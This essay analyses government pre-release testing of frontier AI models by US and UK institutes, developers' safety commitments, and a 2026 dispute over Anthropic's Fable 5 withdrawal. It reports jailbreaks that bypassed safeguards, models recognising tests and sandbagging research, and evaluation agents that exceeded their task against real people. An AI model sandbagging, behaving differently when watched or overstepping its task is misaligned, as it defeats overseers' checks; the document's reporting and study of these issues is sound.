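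The charge that developers use regulation against their rivals appears to fit OpenAI's proposal better than Anthropic's, because a licensing requirement can keep a competitor out of the market altogether and a duty to publish a safety plan can't. Altman's proposal would have exempted less capable models, which would have protected small startups but not a new company trying to reach the frontier. OpenAI's conduct in Europe is evidence against the charge. It lobbied there to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category, although a company set on using heavy regulation against its rivals would have welcomed those rules.

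Lobbying over testing before release is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that frontier developers want regulation in order to keep out newcomers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the June 2026 executive order originally asked developers to submit models 90 days before release, and that lobbying reportedly cut this to 30. Rich companies could have survived a long wait more easily than poor ones. If frontier developers lobbied for the change, they preferred faster launches to a higher barrier against newcomers.

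## How government testing before release works

What officials learn from testing a model before release depends on what the developer gives them and how long they have it. CAISI and UK AISI have no power over either.

### How the two institutes began

Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, developers agreed to submit new models to the British institute, according to a statement by the MP Greg Clark that Wired-Gov reproduced. But in 2024 Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get early access to some companies' models. The report worried Clark's parliamentary committee, which called on the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models, according to Computer Weekly.

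In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks, including the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that point. The promises about governments were much weaker. Companies had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that none did.

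The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that the two older agreements remained in place under updated terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order telling agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI", which is probably why the office is now called CAISSI.

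### One model from agreement to launch

The first model the two institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the autumn of 2024. Their joint report shows how most of the process worked for that model.

Anthropic's agreement with the US institute was a memorandum of understanding, and today's agreements are no stricter. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that they aren't contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time. The government therefore can't require a company to sign, stay in the agreement, or hand over a particular model, even one the company knows is dangerous.

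Anthropic let both institutes use the upgraded model before its release. In such tests, the model normally stays on the developer's servers and the testers send it requests. Other access varies. By 2025, Anthropic was giving the institutes prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with different levels of protection. OpenAI had given UK AISI a helpful-only version of a model and some of the hidden reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. This extra access can save testers days of working around refusals. The institutes can ask for it, but developers don't have to provide it.

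The joint report describes the testing as done in a limited period with finite resources but does not give the number of days. Neither institute could extend that period.

The institutes tested four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards held up. For the cyber tests, they connected the model to software tools, let it try to break into practice systems, and counted how often it succeeded. They gave older models the same tasks for comparison. The upgraded Claude solved 36 per cent of UK AISI's tasks at "apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best older model. In a US test, the model had to improve other machine-learning systems, and was scored from 0 per cent for no improvement to 100 per cent for the best human result. It averaged 57 per cent, against 48 per cent for the best older model.

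The institutes choose their own tests, so a developer can't simply rule a subject out. But the institutes can't make a developer hand over the results of its internal tests.

Testers report their findings to the developer and may later publish a summary, but they don't award a pass. UK AISI said early on that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Developers have no duty to reply to the findings or publish them.

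The US institute found that jailbreaks that were already public worked in most cases against the safeguards of the upgraded Claude version it tested. This was the most worrying finding about the model, though the institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness. Anthropic announced no change in response. In Britain, too, testers can at most "suggest mitigations", in the words of a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

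Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the joint report appeared. The report therefore helped customers and researchers understand the model but could not inform a public debate about whether to release it. The institutes had no power to delay the launch. A good test result also doesn't protect a developer, since the US government can still act against a model it has tested, as it did with Fable 5.

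### What later tests found and changed

In December 2024 the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The US institute gave it 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent of them, including three cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison had solved. The best earlier model solved 35 per cent. Other researchers can repeat a test that uses public challenges, but a model may have seen the solutions during training and could be recalling some of them. UK AISI partly avoids this problem by keeping many of its tasks private.

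The 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, had a clearer effect. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. UK AISI worked on the same product's protections against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

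The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before launch, because CAISI found the flaws in a product that customers were already using. CAISI's early access may still have made the discovery possible.

CAISI's testers also got past Anthropic's safeguards, either by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. Anthropic said that one discovery led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because patching that single trick would have left the underlying problem in place.

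In April 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos Preview's ability to carry out a cyberattack, rather than its safeguards. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Westminster Brief reported that, in a parliamentary debate that May, the government credited the institute with engaging with Anthropic before Mythos was deployed.

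| Model | Launch | When findings were published | Known change to safeguards | Known change to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | November 2024 | None announced | None |
| o1 | December 2024 | December 2024, after launch | None announced | None |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | September 2025 | OpenAI fixed two flaws | None, since CAISI found them after launch |
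| Mythos Preview | Limited preview only, April 2026 | April 2026 | None announced | None known; Anthropic restricted access after its own tests |

None of these tests is known to have changed a launch date. But a developer that delays a model after a bad result has little reason to say so, and most of the institutes' work is unpublished. UK AISI alone had tested over 30 models by April 2026. The published cases may not be typical.

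Safeguards have improved over the same period. In a December 2025 report on trends, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first model that worked across a wide range of harmful biology requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. The institute still found such a jailbreak for every system it tested. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from government testing, because developers also run their own tests and pay outside specialists to attack their models.

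### Weaknesses of the tests

Testers often have very little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some recent models, compared with months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The report was about OpenAI's testing in general, but a government institute that gets access from OpenAI on the same schedule has much the same problem.

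Some simple arithmetic shows what a short test can miss. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that testers see no misbehaviour in *n* independent conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers need roughly 3/*p* conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, where *p* is the probability that it appears in any one conversation. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, that means about 300,000. A popular chatbot could handle 100 million conversations in a few days, and the same fault would then appear about 1,000 times. Good testers do better than random sampling because they look for trouble deliberately. But they have to guess where to look, and they only have time to follow up some of their guesses.

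The model that testers examine may also differ from the one the public gets. Developers usually keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an institute that starts early tests an unfinished version, while one that waits has less time. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI said the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released. That may well be true of their general abilities, but a small change to a filter can make an old jailbreak fail or a new one work. Testing again after launch would catch some of these differences, and CAISI's agreements allow it.

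Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and behave better when they do. Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of conversations in one set of automated trials. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. UK AISI was among the outside groups that tested the model. Test awareness affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do, because a model that solves a hard cyber task has shown the ability whether or not it suspects a test. A model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

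*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by UK AISI researchers and outside colleagues, examined whether testers could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team trained such models, and another tried to tell them apart from normal ones. Studying the models' behaviour and internal workings didn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. A short period of extra training on correct examples worked much better at restoring a model's full performance, although it could also improve a normal model. The most promising method therefore requires permission to retrain the model, which is more access than testers usually get.

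Money and staff also limit testing, particularly in Washington. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The budget is about 18 per cent of that estimate. The estimate covers everything that President Trump's AI action plan asks of the office, not only tests of new models, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is for testing alone. Still, with five developers releasing models every few months, a small office has to choose which models to examine closely.

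CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House pushed out one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his links to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, said in May that the new agreements would help the office expand its work "at a critical moment". By November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Later that month it did ask for public comment on a draft guide, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon, beyond what other tools offer.) The guide covers evaluation methods and doesn't disclose what CAISI found in any particular model.

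OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the American process. After negotiations with the government over GPT-5.6, he called it "very productive" and said the company would learn how to improve it next time, Axios reported. OpenAI had just received permission, or something like it, to launch its main product, so he had good reason to speak well of the process.

Testing dangerous abilities carries its own risk. During one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These precautions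 are sensible, but restricting internet access also takes away tools a real attacker would have, so the results may understate what a model can do.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The companies that signed in Seoul had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks out of 20 signatories (the original 16 and four that joined later), so about two-fifths had missed the deadline. A published framework could also commit a company to little. The draft xAI released in February applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but published one in August, after it had launched its Grok 4 model.

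The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in 2023 to publish reports on new models that advanced the state of the art. The company said the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a six-page document, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called "meager". Google released a longer technical report at the end of the month.

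In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Much of the dispute is about what counts as deployment. Google's report was three weeks late if releasing an experimental version to millions of people counts, but on time if only general availability does. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. This is the more sensible definition, because labelling a model "experimental" doesn't make any harm it causes less severe.

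OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report a few weeks after the Gemini launch. It said the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. Developers thus decide for themselves when a launch has happened and which models need a safety report.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) looked more broadly, scoring 16 companies on the promises described in the section on ChatGPT. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The scores were based only on public information, so a low score may mean that a company kept a promise without disclosing it, except where the promise was about transparency, which a company effectively breaks by not disclosing.

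Promises to let governments test models are harder to check than promises to publish. The number of models UK AISI has tested suggests access became routine after a slow start in 2024. But outsiders have no complete list of the models it tested, the ones it had access to before launch, or the ones it asked for and was refused. The parliamentary proposal to name developers that didn't submit their models would have provided some of this information.

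### Whether American or British testers go first

Until 2026 the two institutes had sometimes tested a model side by side. On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

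The administration's stated reason was that US systems should be secure before American companies shared the models with partners. This argument has some force for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, since anyone with early access can find those flaws before American agencies have repaired them. The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early work on Mythos Preview and with the joint tests of 2024, though those tests took place under the previous administration.

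Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. Kelly links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, UK AISI could use the public versions like any other customer, but only with their safeguards in place, and it had lost the chance to warn the developers before launch. The institute was still strengthening its security after the August incident, so it could not have run all of its riskiest cyber tests that month anyway.

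On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, since the White House had made its request before Politico found out about it.

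The episode showed how little UK AISI can do if a foreign government objects. The institute wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Ministers have also shown little enthusiasm for giving it new powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), when a minister was asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get them, the minister answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

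In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). They also acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give UK AISI a legal basis for testing products like GPT-6 Sol, but not a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to Americans.

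## Fable 5: tested by government, launched and withdrawn

American and British government testers examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government forced the model offline. The dispute began with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and decided not to sell to the public.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without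 detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Anyone with access to the model could have used it to attack the same software. Withholding it could only delay this risk, because Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon (in June it estimated 6 to 12 months). Project Glasswing, a limited preview, was meant to give defenders time for repairs. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the start, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Partners used the model to search their own systems for flaws so they could fix them before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

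Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the slow part, since people still had to verify each one, report it and get a patch installed.

US agencies helped choose who got access, although no law required Anthropic to ask them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted security agencies about the 40 or so companies that got access after the launch partners. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

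Anthropic then told officials about roughly 50 other organisations that already had access, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which drew on the same report, says Anthropic didn't identify them for several days and officials began to consider export controls. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

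Both sides agree that Anthropic cut off the carrier's access when the White House asked. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company acted without a threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). The Post's story relies on anonymous officials, and Gizmodo points out that the newspaper belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, which was also involved in what followed. But if the story is right, some officials distrusted Anthropic before Fable 5 existed as a product.

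### From launch to withdrawal

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It also said that a general release of such a capable model would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, as far as it knew, no other company had either. It launched Fable 5 a week later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on such safeguards in the month before the launch. Even so, an official who had read the 2 June announcement had some reason to ask what had changed in the week between it and the launch.

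Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which launched the same day with fewer safeguards and only for a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so a user who got slightly past the filter would probably reach only safe material. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed.

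Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | Government testers attack the safeguards; Anthropic tells officials the planned date, according to a source close to it |
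| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
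| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan report. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

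Senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings, and that the administration felt it had "proof". In three calls that day, officials failed to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the letter. When Amodei called him to say that Anthropic would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

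Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. CAISI and the NSA judged the engineers' first changes to the safeguards inadequate, the same official said, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved later ones. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials knew who would be using it, which they could not know for Fable.

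### The conflicting accounts

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, gave the administration's side on X the day after the letter. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes his post in detail. Other officials spoke anonymously to Axios and to Fox Business, which published *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic published statements, and people close to it spoke to the same outlets.

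| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Sacks and other officials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether government had agreed to the launch | It gave explicit approval (Anthropic); it heard the date several times and did not object (a source close to the company) | Anthropic failed to "honor" the new executive order |
| How serious the jailbreak was | Narrow, and useful only for things that other public models could already do | It opened up the cyber abilities of Mythos |
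| Whether Anthropic refused to act | It got no details and 90 minutes' notice, and never refused to fix anything | Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Whether Amodei was available on 12 June | He joined a call within 75 minutes of the first request | His staff said he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false" |

The source on Anthropic's side makes a weaker claim about consent than the company does, because an official who hears a launch date and says nothing has not approved it. The new executive order was voluntary, so Anthropic had no formal approval to obtain. Several people told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic Fable would be the order's first test case. If so, the two sides may have left the same conversations with different ideas of what they had agreed to.

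The published evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reader, but other security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

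Anthropic's account changed. On 12 June the company described a technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. It did not mention the code for exploiting one of them until 30 June.

The officials' case is stronger if it rests on how much Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the same model too dangerous for the public without them. A bypass that unlocks only routine security work doesn't prove that anyone can unlock the model's other capabilities. But Amazon had found the bypass within two days of launch, and a cautious official could reasonably ask what attackers would find in a month.

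Whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw depends partly on what a fix would have involved. Anthropic had to train a new classifier, and more than two weeks passed before the government was satisfied. Nobody could have done that in 90 minutes, so complying that day would have meant withdrawing the model, which Anthropic declined to do voluntarily. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first said it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. The first source thought a more serious response would have avoided the controls. That is possible, but officials were already discussing export controls before the launch.

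The officials also gave more than one reason for acting. Sacks said that the restriction could end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which Anthropic could not do for it (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Albergotti reported that suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos was part of the motive (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

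### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, including software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, can write to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect without public rule-making, and the bureau had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Fable 5 case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

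On paper, the letter left Americans free to use Fable 5. They lost access because of how several rules and practical problems combined:

- Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
- The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Permanent residents of the United States didn't count as foreign.
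- Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once.
- Many requests reach a model through customers' own software, so even an American company with an account might pass them on from a foreign employee.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for giving access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. If the official's account of Lutnick's call with Amodei is accurate, the department deliberately used a law about foreigners to recall a product from Americans as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued this.

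Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside the controls as long as the user received no underlying technology or source code. A Fable user receives answers, while the weights stay on the servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

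The two legal provisions in the letter also fitted the case poorly. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that they said this provision requires. The other provision concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, so it was an odd basis for a ban that also covered civilian users in countries such as Canada and Japan.

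*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the order's legal framework at least plausible. Model weights fit the definition of controlled technology well, and some of a model's answers might too, if they contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them. A ban on all access would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disputed.

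The government could also have pointed to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By analogy, every answer from a model shouldn't count as a release of the model just because its answers can be used to copy it.

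Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the letter before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed it because the procedure for such letters didn't require them to, and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Even if that evaluation was sound, it doesn't settle whether Congress had given the bureau power over remote access.

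### What Anthropic agreed to

In more than 99 per cent of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had reported. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes. Both could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but the first fixes for this gap were incomplete.

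The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published four:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the testers.
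- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These commitments build on work Anthropic was already doing, and none of them gives the government a formal veto. The promise of early access covers only models that "materially advance" relevant capabilities, and people could disagree about which ones qualify. In its description, Anthropic also doesn't say how long testers will have or what happens if they find a problem.

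Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of discovery. Moussouris said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask, so others could presumably have found the same gap. The proposal didn't explain how to turn the four scores into a decision, and the two sides would probably have disagreed about that in June.

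### Why testing did not protect the launch

Engagement before launch had some practical benefits in this case. Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws before Fable 5 was available outside the groups Anthropic had chosen. Government testers found no universal jailbreak, which was useful evidence, although it could not show that none existed. CAISI's involvement may have helped Anthropic restore access to the model, because its researchers could compare the safeguards before and after the repairs.

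CAISI tests models but does not approve them, so working with it gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep the product on sale. Anthropic and the government also had not agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify a withdrawal. Anthropic had said publicly that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable and had designed its safeguards to limit the damage from them, but officials treated the discovery of a narrow jailbreak as grounds for taking the model down.

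The lack of an agreed standard explains more of the record than anything else. Both sides knew that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard and roughly what the model had then produced, yet they drew opposite conclusions. Anthropic admits that the industry has no accepted way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. An official had told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. That implies a standard based on a model's underlying ability, whereas Amazon's report was about safeguards.

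Divisions between agencies also fit the evidence. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls while CAISI was testing Fable and, by Anthropic's account, the government was approving its launch. The Center for AI Safety notes that the June executive order had divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, so a developer could satisfy one part of the government without satisfying another. These divisions are only part of the explanation, though, because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter.

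The evidence for political hostility is mixed. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that breaking with it had been right. Officials complained about Anthropic's manner as well as its safeguards. One source told Axios that an attitude fix might be the solution, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the record gives him some support. The administration had been repairing its relations with Anthropic and had approved the list of 111 organisations. It also asked OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Hostility may therefore explain the speed and harshness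 of the response better than the concern about the model.

Amazon's report was new evidence, and it explains why the government acted that Friday, but it doesn't fully explain the government's actions. The NSA had wanted controls before the report existed, and the government left other models alone after experts showed that they had the same weakness. If the government had been responding only to the report, it would also have had little reason to keep Mythos 5 from its trusted users, who were supposed to have those abilities.

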